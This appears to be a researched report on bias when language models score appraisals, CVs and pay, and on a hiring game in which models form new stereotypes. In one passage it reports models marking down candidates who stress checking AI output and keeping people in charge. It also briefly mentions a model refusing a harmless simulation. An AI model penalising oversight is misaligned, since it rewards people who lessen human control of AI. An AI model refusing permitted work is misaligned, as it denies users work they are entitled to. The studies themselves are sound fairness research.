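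In the two sets of annual reviews, GPT-4's scores correlated with the managers' numerical ratings at only 0.49 and 0.44. The expert readers did about as well, at 0.54 and 0.43. An employer that replaced managers' ratings with a model's scores of their comments would therefore change the ranking of many employees, even if the model read every comment perfectly. Speer and colleagues point out that some of these managers listed results, some gave tips for improvement, and many used company jargon. A model could mistake a manager's advice to a top employee for criticism.

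Comments contain useful information. Speer's earlier work found that scores based on them helped to explain promotions, departures and later ratings beyond what the numerical ratings explained. But a result from one employer may not hold at another. With the same instructions, GPT-3.5's scores correlated with the expert readings at 0.87 for one set of online managers' comments and at 0.60 for the wholesaler's. These tests date from March 2024, and newer models probably interpret jargon better, but that wouldn't remove a manager's favouritism from the text.

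Raters' comments can also contain a bias that is missing from their scores. *Assessment of Gender-Based Linguistic Differences in Physician Trainee Evaluations of Medical Faculty* (2019) found that medical trainees gave male and female teachers nearly identical average ratings, 0.02 points apart, but described them in different words. In *Beyond the Scores* (2025), assessors gave male and female emergency-medicine residents similar scores, but their comments sometimes showed that they had interpreted the same behaviour with a gender bias.

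If a hospital had a model score such comments, the model's scores could show a gap between men and women that the assessors' own scores didn't. The gap would look new to the staff, even though the model had inherited the bias from the text. However, different words don't always lead to different scores, and the 2019 study describes the differences it found as not innately negative.

### The same facts in different words

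The closest thing to a rewording test is *LLM-REVal* (2025), in which a model rewrote human-written research papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the reported results. The more of a paper the model rewrote, the higher model reviewers scored it. Some of that increase may be fair, because clear writing is part of a good paper. But it isn't part of most jobs, so a higher score for a warehouse supervisor's polished self-review wouldn't reflect better work.

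All three model reviewers in *LLM-REVal* also scored papers about the limitations of AI lower than other papers with the same human scores. The study suggests this may be because chatbot training favours positive answers. A self-review that openly describes a failed project might lose marks for the same reason, though the comparison is loose because the papers are about other people's systems, not the writer's own work.

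Modest phrasing may also lower people's scores. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B gave a score of 1 to an interview answer about feedback that began "I try to take it constructively". The study suggests that the tentative wording caused the low score. But the model's stated reason was a lack of detail, and the answer was a single sentence with no example, so this case doesn't establish whether the wording mattered. If models mark down hedging, they would favour employees who are comfortable praising themselves, as many managers already do.

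### Names and dialect

A model may also read a text differently because of who seems to have written it. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, collected more than four million yes-or-no judgements from 19 models. In the larger of two experiments, he put first names associated with different ethnic groups into 211 short introductions and asked the models 39 questions about the people, such as whether they were intelligent, self-disciplined or hireable. One introduction said only that the person enjoyed quiet moments at home and that routine suited them, so the models had little information besides the name.

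Each result is the difference between two yes-rates. A gap of −0.06 means six fewer yeses per 100 answers for the minority name than for the White one. Most gaps were smaller than that, and only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant. Asian names, for example, got 4.3 more yeses per 100 answers for intelligence and 3.2 fewer for leadership. On hireability, the models slightly favoured Arab, Asian and Black names.

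The second experiment changed the dialect. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. In AAVE, "I be checking the orders" means that the speaker checks them regularly. Törnberg wrote 15 introductions in both standard American English and AAVE, with the same content, and the gaps were far larger:

| Question | Black name instead of White name | AAVE instead of standard English |
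|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −0.009 | −0.774 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| Is the person hireable? | +0.031 | −0.305 |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −0.060 | −0.148 |

The gap can range from −1 to 1. A gap of −0.774 means that if the models called the tone professional in 90 of 100 answers about the standard versions, they did so in about 13 of 100 about the AAVE versions. All 19 models judged the AAVE versions less professional, by 0.145 to 0.988.

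A convention that many readers share might explain why a model rates AAVE as unprofessional, but it doesn't justify the gaps in hireability or self-discipline, because both versions gave the same facts about the person. The size of the gaps is less certain. Törnberg inserted AAVE features systematically, so the texts may contain more of them than most people's writing at work. The models also saw both dialects in the same batch, which may have increased the contrast. No human judged the introductions, so the study can't show whether the models reduced, inherited or amplified human bias.

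At work, dialect would matter most in self-reviews and peer comments, since a manager's notes are in the manager's own English. Removing names, as Summers suggested for checking a review, would leave the dialect in place. An audit that only swaps names could also give an employer false reassurance, as Törnberg warns.

### Important supporters and opinions about AI

Praise from a famous or powerful person is another cue. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, which found the shift of 12 to 13 percentage points, tested a single pair of business plans. The instructions said that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed one plan, and the model chose between the plans 20 times with each name. Thiel's and Musk's names had almost the same effect. The reported comparison has no version without a backer, so part of the shift could come from the unknown name making the plan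 less appealing.

Whether this was bias is also debatable. The question was which business was more likely to succeed, and a start-up with Thiel's money and contacts may well have better chances. Appraisals raise the same difficulty. A peer comment that the chief executive loved Priya's presentation is some evidence that the presentation was good. It is also evidence that her manager let her give it. A colleague who prepared equally good slides for someone else to present won't have such a comment in the file, and a model that reads only the file can't correct for that.

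An employee's opinion of AI can also affect a model's judgement. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model write four versions of the self-introduction in each of 566 real CVs, keeping the facts the same. One version expressed trust in AI, a sceptical one stressed checking its output and keeping people in charge, a neutral one mentioned using AI for practical tasks, and the fourth didn't mention AI. Seven models then chose between versions of the same CV.

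The sceptical version lost to each of the others with every model. It lost to the trusting version by 42 to 81 points and to the version without AI by 6 to 62. These margins are the difference between wins and losses per 100 comparisons, so 81 points means roughly 90 losses and 10 wins. The trusting version had no consistent advantage over the one that mentioned AI neutrally. It won by 37 points with GPT-4o and lost by 34 with Gemini 3 Flash.

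These margins exaggerate how much the attitude matters, because even a slight preference can decide nearly every comparison when two CVs are otherwise identical. Mao and colleagues found that the effect was limited when candidates also differed in their qualifications. Still, an accountant who writes in a self-review that she checks every figure the AI produces could score a little below a colleague who writes that AI has transformed his work.

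Skill with AI is a real merit in some jobs, but mentioning AI also helped applicants for jobs such as chef. Instructing the screening models to separate attitudes from merit reduced this preference. The caution that the models marked down may also be valuable. In a follow-up simulation, GPT-4o played company boards that voted on proposals. Boards told to trust AI approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, compared with 14.9% for sceptical boards, and both approved 97.5% of the sound ones. Real directors may not behave as GPT-4o played them.

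### Feedback written by a model

Models may also overrate feedback that a model wrote. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) compared feedback from OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants on 90 programming students' answers. Three researchers scored each message out of 10 without knowing who had written it. They gave o1 an average of 8.50, higher than seven of the nine assistants. When a model scored the same messages, it rated o1's feedback higher than the researchers had and the assistants' feedback lower. Part of o1's lead in the model's scores was therefore deserved, and the rest came from the model's preference for o1's feedback.

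The study measured the quality of feedback, whereas an appraisal model uses feedback to judge the person described. The result would apply to appraisals if the model gave more weight to comments it rates as well written. Suppose one of Ben's colleagues has a chatbot write three confident paragraphs of criticism and another types two lines of praise. The first colleague could have more influence on Ben's score, even if the second worked with him more closely.

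A model could score a chatbot's writing style higher but still mark a document down for being labelled as a chatbot's work. That would explain the apparent conflict with the filename test, in which documents with such a label scored lower than those with a human name. Employees who used a chatbot without mentioning it would then do best.

### What a summary leaves out

A summary adds another step between the source text and the score. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 Americans' opinions on each of two public questions and asked respondents whether they thought most people disagreed with them. Every model's summaries represented those who thought so less well than they represented everyone else. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes similar findings in earlier work. It can help to give a model structured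 instructions to work out how common each view is before summarising, but this is less reliable with smaller models.

Peer feedback usually consists of a handful of comments, which can all fit in a summary, so the problem may be smaller than with 1,000 opinions. Models still have trouble with employee feedback. CXM's *AI Handles Simple People Data Well, But Falls Short* reports that seven models, tested on 84 tasks, scored 76% to 82% on questions with clear numerical answers, but only 14% to 57% when they had to turn scattered comments into a specific recommendation. Perceptyx, which backed the test, sells employee-feedback services and benefits if general chatbots look inadequate.

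Martyn Redstone of Warden AI told CXM that a model summarising mixed feedback tends to favour whichever pattern is most frequent or most noticeable. These can conflict, so a summary of four mild comments and one angry one might mainly reflect either the mild comments or the angry one.

Leaving out a dissenting comment can reduce bias or add to it. Suppose five colleagues' comments about Ben would correspond to scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1. The average is 3.4, but a summary of the common view would lead to a 4. If the fifth colleague has a grudge, dropping the comment removes the bias more completely than averaging would. But if only the fifth colleague has seen Ben with clients, dropping it loses the most important evidence about that part of his job. It's often impossible to tell which is true from the comments alone, so a useful summary would include the dissent and what each colleague was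 able to observe.

Summaries could also treat groups of people differently, but the evidence is mixed. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o 70 requests, such as loan applications and job offers, and varied the person's age, gender and background. When the models decided directly, they favoured women, younger people and some backgrounds, including African-American. Huijzer and Chen then had the models summarise the requests, removed the demographic words and asked for decisions based on the summaries. Apart from some age differences with GPT-3.5 in English, little bias remained, so the models had selected and worded the facts in much the same way for everyone.

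This suggests that an employer could reduce some bias by having a model summarise feedback and removing identifying details before scoring. Rewording the feedback might also remove an employee's dialect. The choice of model matters, though. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) swapped the gender in the care records of 617 older people in London and had models summarise both versions. Llama 3 showed no gender differences. Google's Gemma focused more on men's health problems and played down women's needs more often.

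### Polished drafts hide weak evidence

Drafting tools can also change a comment's tone before anyone scores it. In one example from *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), the human draft of an email to an employee with a newborn son included the words "we are a very rigid company". Claude 3.5 Haiku's version opened by congratulating the employee and acknowledged how hard it is to balance work and family.

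If a drafting tool makes the manager's cold notes on Ben as warm as her notes on Ana, it narrows the gap in tone. But Ben's three early projects are still missing, and the warm wording makes the omission harder to notice. The tool could also soften criticism that an employee deserved and needed to hear.

The drafting model may not add much gender bias. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (2026) found no significant differences between men's and women's letters in length or broad measures of language, though they differed slightly in some kinds of words. The greater risk is probably that the manager's notes contain little evidence and that, as Dellarocas warned, the polished writing hides this.

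A second model could check whether a draft describes anything the employee did. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* (2025) describes an earlier language tool that was used on supervisors' comments in medical training. The tool detected suggestions for improvement with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5, but its score for detecting descriptions of performance was only 0.615. Current models may do better, but even a perfect checker could confirm only that the draft contains an example, not that the example is typical of the employee's work.

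### Records of work instead of descriptions

Dellarocas proposes using AI to find evidence instead of writing about it. A manager judging an analyst's strategic thinking would ask the system for the memo in which the analyst corrected a flawed assumption, or the review of a failed project that the analyst turned around. Each item would link to the original document so the manager could check it. Employees would see the material first and choose what to include, and the AI would never produce a rating.

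This would reduce some of the bias in adjectives. A committee can read a memo and disagree with the manager about its quality, which it can't do with the word "brilliant". This could also help an employee whose manager has forgotten most of what they did that year.

The records also have biases, however. Managers still decide who gets the best projects, so the system may correctly report that Ana wrote the decisive memos while Ben did routine maintenance. Sales figures depend on who got the best territory. Meeting transcripts favour people who speak up, and a colleague who suggested the idea beforehand may not appear in them. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) expresses hope that AI could reveal who drafts, questions and rethinks the work as well as who talks in meetings. That is plausible for a team that works in shared documents, but a nurse or a shift supervisor leaves far fewer written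 records.

The search can introduce bias too. Dellarocas suggests asking an AI assistant for examples of an employee changing a project's direction or helping someone solve a technical problem. Such a request covers only successes, and a year of files will probably contain one for almost anybody. Letting employees choose the evidence adds to the leniency and rewards those who are good at presenting themselves. A fairer search would also cover failures and use the same request for everyone in the same job.

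Protecting privacy makes mentoring harder to recognise. Dellarocas would keep private messages and casual conversations out of reviews, which protects staff from constant surveillance. But he also wants reviews to recognise mentoring, and much of it happens in those exchanges. An employer that follows his rules will find plenty of evidence that someone wrote a design document, but little that a colleague spent an hour on the phone explaining how to write it.

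## The same record under a different name: bonuses and hiring

Researchers can run name-swap tests on both managers and language models, and can vary other signs of a person's gender, race or disability in the same way. Most tests of models use job applications, but the best-known study of managers is about bonuses.

### Equal reviews, unequal bonuses

In *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, Castilla and Benard (2010) ran three experiments with 445 people who had managerial experience. Participants read about a company and several of its employees, then recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals. Two of the employees, Michael and Patricia, had identical records.

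According to Quartz, the managers who read a promise of pay based purely on performance set Michael's bonus $46 higher than Patricia's. Managers whose description didn't mention fairness set Patricia's bonus $51 higher. The message about merit moved the gap by $97 in Michael's favour. If the two groups were equally large, a researcher who pooled them would have found a gap of only $2.50 and might have concluded that gender made no difference.

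Castilla's explanation is that people who believe their system is fair check their own judgement less, so prejudices they would otherwise catch affect pay. In support, Quartz cites a 2001 experiment by the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller. People who had first had the chance to reject sexist statements were more inclined to hire a man over an equally qualified woman. The explanation fits the $46, but it doesn't explain why the other managers favoured Patricia instead of treating the two equally. Perhaps they were overcorrecting for a bias they suspected in themselves.

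Castilla had already found a similar gap among real staff at a large service company, where one manager rated each employee and a second manager set the pay. According to SHRM's *Can Merit-Based Rewards Increase Gender and Race Bias?*, women and minorities did not get lower ratings than white men, but they got smaller raises than white men with the same score, job and supervisor. A model that rated employees fairly would not have closed this gap, because it arose after the rating.

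Quartz reports that women at another company got smaller bonuses than men with equal reviews because the money went to whoever asked for it, and men asked more often. The gap disappeared when the company used a fixed rule, without AI, to pay every earned bonus automatically.

A language model has no belief in its own fairness that could make it careless, but a sentence about meritocracy in its instructions could still change its recommendations. An employer could check by running the same records with and without that sentence. Castilla has since run a test with a thousand AI agents, according to *KI bei Lohnentscheiden* (2026), a guest column in the Swiss business publication Bilanz. He doesn't seem to have published the test's models, design or results, so we can't yet tell from it whether models repeat the managers' pattern.

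In *AI is reinventing hiring*, Castilla argues that algorithms will mirror existing inequities, and gives the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon scrapped because it penalised CVs containing the word "women". His argument is about systems that learn from an employer's past decisions. General-purpose language models, however, have often favoured the groups that human employers disadvantage.

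### Teacher applications in Texas

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They obtained 1,373 applications through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. A model read the job requirements, the CV and a transcript of the interview. It then summarised the candidate's qualifications and gave several scores from 1 to 5, including an overall hiring recommendation.

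With the applicants' own details left in, the results depended on which scores counted as a pass. If only a 5 counted, GPT-3.5 passed women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. If a 4 also counted, White applicants passed more often and the gender gap nearly disappeared. All these differences were imprecisely estimated, and some groups may have had better applicants.

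The researchers therefore made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other clues. They gave these to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models rated female versions moderately higher than male ones, and generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic versions moderately higher than White ones. The racial gaps were smaller with Mistral's models.

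The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race.

The audit can't show which candidates would have made good teachers, and all eight models are now old. It also offers a warning for employers who plan to remove names from staff reviews, because removing names and pronouns from the original applications had little effect on the differences in pass rates between groups. Those differences must have come mostly from the rest of the application, which could include real qualifications as well as other clues to a person's identity.

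### Twenty-nine models and 177 occupations

A larger study, Wang, Shen and Thaler's *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (May 2026), found effects in the same direction for women and Black candidates, but not for disabled candidates. The researchers tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. They built the candidates' qualifications from public labour-market data and stated each person's gender, race and disability outright, instead of hinting at them with a name.

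They measured bias by comparing how often a model chose two groups with equal qualifications:

log discrimination ratio = ln(selection rate of the disadvantaged group ÷ selection rate of the other group)

A value of 0 means equal treatment. A value of −0.379 means a ratio of 0.68, or 32% fewer selections. For human employers, Wang and colleagues used earlier experiments in which researchers sent out matched applications and counted positive responses:

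| Comparison between equal candidates | Human employers | Models with chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black compared with White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

Every model with chatbot training favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The advantage for women was about as large as the advantage from an extra year of education. Some models favoured disabled candidates and others penalised them, with a small penalty on average.

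The human and model figures come from different applications, so the comparison is rough. An explicit statement that someone is Black may also affect a model more than a name does. In Törnberg's study, names alone made little difference to most answers.

### How the researchers traced the effect to training

Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after chatbot training, which they call alignment. This training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

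The percentages sound dramatic partly because the effects started out tiny. Working back from the published figures gives these approximate gaps in selection rates:

| Group | Before chatbot training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.6% more | 13.5% more |
| Black candidates | 1.9% more | 10.0% more |
| Disabled candidates | 3.4% fewer | 8.4% fewer |

Before the training, the models' choices also had almost nothing to do with candidates' qualifications. The training increased the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%, not just the weight of gender, race and disability, so most of the growth in bias came with a general ability to tell candidates apart. Relative to qualifications, gender counted roughly 1.1 to 1.5 times as much as before, race about the same, and disability less. A disabled candidate still loses more often to an equally qualified competitor.

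The researchers next looked at where the gaps arose. After chatbot training, the models gave women, Black people and disabled people more credit for the same general skills, but also penalized them more when a profile contained no work experience. Human employers do something similar when they fill gaps in a CV with assumptions about a group. At average qualifications, the extra credit outweighed the extra penalty by a wide margin for women and least clearly for disabled candidates.

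To explain why disability fared worst, the researchers examined Olmo-3, the only model family in the study whose training data is fully public. In the safety part of its chatbot training data, 4.6% of about 110,000 examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider in examples that argued for a group's equality, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

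A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers also measured how strongly information about a candidate's group pushed the decision towards hiring at each layer, before and after the training. By the last layer, the training had shifted the effect of race by +0.44, gender by +0.27 and disability by −0.08.

The paired comparison is good evidence that chatbot training caused the change, since the two versions of a model shared everything else. The evidence that the number of examples matters is weaker, because nobody varied that number. There were more examples about racial equality than gender equality, yet across the models the advantage was larger for women than for Black candidates. Retraining Olmo-3 with more material about disability would test the idea directly.

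Bone and colleagues' experiment with ten other models also found an advantage for Black and female applicants, and chatbot training made most of those models less favourable to older people. Developers may have aimed their corrections mainly at race and gender, and so done less for older and disabled candidates, but neither study tested this.

### Audits that found the opposite

Other audits found models favouring white people and men. University of Washington researchers had three models rank CVs. The models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time, and never preferred a Black man's name to a white man's. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes what appears to be the same study, which used more than 550 CVs, each under 80 names, and modelled its procedure on search systems that rank documents.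 Such systems may have different biases from a chatbot asked for a hiring recommendation.

Pay may be another exception, and it matters more for appraisal. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports that researchers from Harvard and MIT analysed 86,000 AI responses and found that salary advice for the same candidate differed greatly by gender, to women's disadvantage. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) summarises an audit in PNAS, which found that gender bias built up from CV writing to the shortlist and also affected pay recommendations. A model might therefore favour a woman in hiring but still suggest a lower salary for her, which an employer that had tested only the hiring decision would miss.

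A model can also treat groups differently without any clear gap in their average scores. In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, GPT rated identical start-up pitches under different founders' names 26,000 times. It did not systematically give minority founders lower scores, and it avoided ranking them last, but they were no more likely to win. At work, the same pattern would protect some employees from the bottom grade without helping them get promoted, so an employer would need to check each grade separately.

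### A reversed bias is still unequal treatment

Compared with human employers, Wang's models reduced the bias against disabled candidates, amplified the small advantage for women, and favoured Black candidates, whom the employers were biased against. Calling the models "biased" or "less biased than people" hides most of these differences. The models didn't inherit the employers' racial bias, but two people with the same record still got different results because of their race.

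The reversal is a poor way to compensate for unfair managers, because a model that reacts to a name gives the same help to people who need it and people who don't. Suppose two Black employees both deserve a 4.0. One has a prejudiced manager whose comments would justify only a 3.7, and the other has a fair manager. If the model adds 0.15 for each name, they get 3.85 and 4.15. Their average is the correct 4.0, so a comparison of group averages would show no problem, but both scores are wrong. The first employee is still underrated, and the second now has an advantage over a White colleague who did equally good work.

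Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* likewise cautions against treating the Texas result as a "fairness fix", because it may reflect overcorrection during training. A developer could also change that training in the next version, which would make a bonus scheme that relied on the reversal unfair in a different way.

### What carries over to appraisal

An employer can use this method by running the same review under different names and comparing the scores. It should test its own model and instructions, because the direction of bias found in someone else's audit doesn't reliably predict the direction in its own system. As the example of Ana and Ben showed, a model can pass this test and still inherit bias from the manager's comments.

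The effect sizes carry over less well to appraisals. A slight preference can decide a choice between near-equals, as with the paired CVs in Mao's study, but it might shift a score on a five-point appraisal scale by only a few hundredths of a point. A name should also matter less when the model is judging a full year of work than when it is judging a one-page profile.

Some employees don't have a full year on file, though. The models in Wang's study penalised women, Black people and disabled people more when work experience was missing. An employee who spent five months on parental or medical leave will have a short review, and a model might show a similar bias there, but none of these studies tested that.

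Hiring audits also involve strangers, while an appraisal model reads comments by someone who knows the employee and may have a stake in the result. The closest published test of models may be Rozado (2026), which covered promotions and layoffs, among other decisions, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New Report* (2026). Models chose between two people whose gender and ethnicity Rozado systematically swapped. Gender, ethnicity and the order in which the two people appeared all affected the choices. Order matters less if a model scores one employee at a time, but it could affect a calibration meeting that asks a model which of two people deserves the last promotion.

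A better test for appraisal would give models Castilla and Benard's task, swapping the names Michael and Patricia and including or omitting the merit message. The models should set the rating and the bonus separately, because at the service company Castilla studied, the ratings were equal and the gap appeared only in pay.

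## Finding group differences that do not exist: a simulated hiring game

Swapping names can reveal a bias that a model already has when it reads a record, but not one that develops later, as the model makes decisions and learns the results. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested for the later kind by having models hire people from made-up groups. They posted the paper in November 2025 and revised it in July 2026 for ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

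### Forty vacancies in Toma City

The game comes from Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, who published a version for human players in 2025 to study how stereotypes form. The player is a hiring consultant in Toma City, a fictional town whose residents come from four villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one new applicant from each village. The player picks an applicant and immediately learns whether that person was a good fit. Each good fit earns a point. The instructions are to make as many good hires as possible.

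The vacancies come from a list of 20 jobs in four categories, which differ in how warm and how competent people expect someone in the job to be. One category includes lawyers and managers, the second doctors and teachers, the third receptionists and childcare aides, and the fourth janitors and cashiers. Each category comes up about ten times in a game, but each job only about twice.

The player knows only which village each applicant comes from. Every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding in every job, whatever their village, but the player isn't told this. A player who picked at random would make 36 good hires on average, and so would one who hired only Tufa.

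### The stratification index

Wu and colleagues measured how strongly a player sorted the groups into different kinds of work. The calculation starts with a group's entropy, which measures how widely its jobs are spread over the four categories:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

stratification index = 2 − average entropy of the groups

Here p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the group's jobs in each category, and a category with no jobs adds nothing to the entropy. Entropy is 2 when the jobs are spread evenly and 0 when they are all in one category. The index therefore runs from 0, when every group does every kind of work equally often, to 2, when each group does only one kind.

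The last column of this table gives an invented example of how ten jobs might be divided among the categories to produce each score:

| Who made the hires | Stratification index | Example for a group with ten jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 5, 2, 2, 1 |
| People | 0.84 | 7, 2, 1, 0 |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 | between 8, 2, 0, 0 and 9, 1, 0, 0 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | between 9, 1, 0, 0 and 10, 0, 0, 0 |

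Random assignment scores above 0 because ten jobs handed out by chance rarely divide evenly. The human figure comes from 200 online participants in Bai's experiment. Each model played 30 games per setting.

The January 2026 version of the paper already included these scores. The researchers added newer models for the July version, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*. *AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见* ("The best-hidden bias in AI hiring"), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about the conference paper, still gives the average as 1.39 (快刀青衣, 2026). *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* reports that the study now covers 15 models from six companies and that o3 remains the most extreme (Yildirim, 2026).

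The index measures how groups are sorted across job categories, so it can miss a group's exclusion from jobs altogether. If a model gave every job to a Tufa, the Tufa would be spread evenly over all four categories and the index would be close to 0, even though the other three villages got no jobs. An employer using the index would also have to count how many people from each group were hired.

### How one result becomes a lasting belief

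快刀青衣 retells the paper's illustration. A model hires an Aima as a teacher, and the hire fails. It then guesses that Aima may be better suited to manual work and hires one as a garbage collector. That hire succeeds, and the model treats the success as showing what Aima are good at. When a doctor's job comes up, it picks a Reku.

Early failures like this are common even when everyone is good. If each group has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed on their first try is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so the chance that at least one fails is 34%. If a player tried each of the game's 16 combinations of group and job category once, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%.

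One failure is weak evidence, and a few more tries would usually correct the mistake. But the player sees results only for the people it hires. A simple rule for estimating a success rate from very few tries shows why the correction may never come:

estimated rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (tries + 2)

A group nobody has tried gets an estimated chance of success of 1/2. If an Aima fails as a doctor, the estimate for Aima in that category falls to 1/3. If a Reku then succeeds, the estimate for Reku rises to 2/3, and a consultant who always picks the highest estimate will hire a Reku again. After eight successes in nine tries, the estimate for Reku is 9/11, or 82%, while the estimate for Aima is still 1/3 because no Aima has been hired since.

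The Tufa and Weki stay at 1/2 even though they haven't failed at anything. One group's first success is therefore enough to shut out the others, and at a 90% success rate most first tries succeed. The models don't necessarily follow this rule, but any player who mostly repeats what has worked will run into the same problem.

Psychologists call this an exploration-exploitation trade-off, in which a player either sticks with what already seems to work or uses a turn to learn about something else. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) showed in two online experiments with 2,404 adults that trying to maximise long-term rewards is enough to produce wrong impressions of equally rewarding groups, even without initial prejudice. Yildirim adds that people who played the hiring game kept their false beliefs after it ended.

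Models explored even less than people did. Within a family of models, newer and larger ones usually sorted the groups more strongly. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results, while weaker ones choose more randomly. The newer models also did better on ordinary bias tests, which consist of separate questions with no history. An employer who upgrades could therefore get a model that passes more of those tests but is quicker to draw conclusions from too little evidence when it has a history to work from.

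### Why training data is an unlikely cause

Because the village names were invented, the models are unlikely to have learned stereotypes about these groups from human writing. To check, Wu and colleagues had five models fill each of the 20 jobs 20 times, presenting each vacancy separately and with no earlier results. The index, calculated across each model's 400 choices, ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, which they describe as well below the random baseline.

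That comparison overstates the effect of chance, because luck evens out over more choices, and 400 random choices would score only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 and Qwen 2.5 scored 0.19 when they answered without reasoning first, which suggests that they slightly preferred some names for some jobs from the start. But a weak starting preference can't explain scores several times higher.

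The better evidence is that the stereotypes changed from one game to the next. The Aima might end up as janitors in one game and as doctors in another, depending on who happened to succeed early. If the models had already held these stereotypes before the game, the same groups should have landed in the same jobs each time. When the researchers used real ethnic groups and jobs stereotypically linked to them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did sort people much more consistently across games, though about as strongly as with the invented groups.

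The particular belief about the Aima is therefore a new bias, since it did not appear in the model's training data. The tendency to form such beliefs isn't new, because people have it too, but it was stronger in the models.

### Which remedies worked

Raising the temperature made little difference, although one might expect more random answers to produce more exploration. Asking the models to reason before answering didn't reliably help in the standard game, and neither did running GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as agents that made each hire through a software tool. As agents, they still scored 1.11 and 1.42, respectively.

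Appeals to fairness had mixed results. The researchers added "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the prompt, told the models that they, the models, valued equality, or described Toma City as a town that valued diversity. Some models sorted the groups less, but the effect was much smaller than that of a reward. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when told that it valued equality.

The reward was a bonus for variety, paid on top of the point for a good hire:

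bonus = 1 ÷ (1 + number of earlier hires from that group in that job category)

A group's first hire in a category earns an extra point, its second earns half a point and its fourth a quarter. Hiring from an untried group is therefore worth 1.9 points on average (0.9 + 1), compared with 1.15 for a group that already has three hires in the category. Even a player who wrongly believed that the untried group succeeded only a third of the time would expect 1.33 points from it, and so would have a reason to try it. With this bonus, almost every model spread the jobs more evenly than random assignment or people who got the same bonus did, but Gemini remained biased.

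The models could explore when their instructions offered a bonus for it, but this doesn't show that they stopped judging the groups to be different, because a model can collect the bonus by rotating through the villages. In a version where the groups really did differ, each being suited to one kind of job, the bonus lowered the number of successful hires.

The models sorted the groups less when every applicant had only a 10% chance of success, especially if they reasoned first. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 without reasoning and 0.31 with it. This fits the explanation above, since a player who rarely sees a success has little reason to settle on one group. The researchers left reasoning models such as o3 out of this test because of the cost. With more realistic success rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o scored 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

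A critic could object that the game encourages stereotyping because the applicants differ only by village. Wu and colleagues tested how much this mattered in a similar game about resettling refugees in Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. When given age and education, most models assigned people almost at random, but the index stayed at around 0.7 for Gemini and Claude.

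So the complaint is partly right, and a staff file with plenty of relevant detail should make this kind of stereotype less likely. But the index tracked only ethnic groups. Some models may have started to explain the results by age or education instead, and a false belief that people over 50 do badly in Toronto would be no better than one about an ethnic group.

### Does it matter if every group does equally well?

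Every strategy in this game earns 36 points on average, so a player loses nothing by settling on one group for each kind of job. Extra exploration would have been wasted effort, and on that view the models did exactly what the mayor asked.

The objection is correct about the score but leaves out the harm to applicants. An Aima who could have been a doctor gets offered only janitorial work, and the mayor's total doesn't reflect that loss. The models also didn't know that the groups were equal, and a strategy that doesn't lower the score when groups are equal could lower it substantially when they differ.

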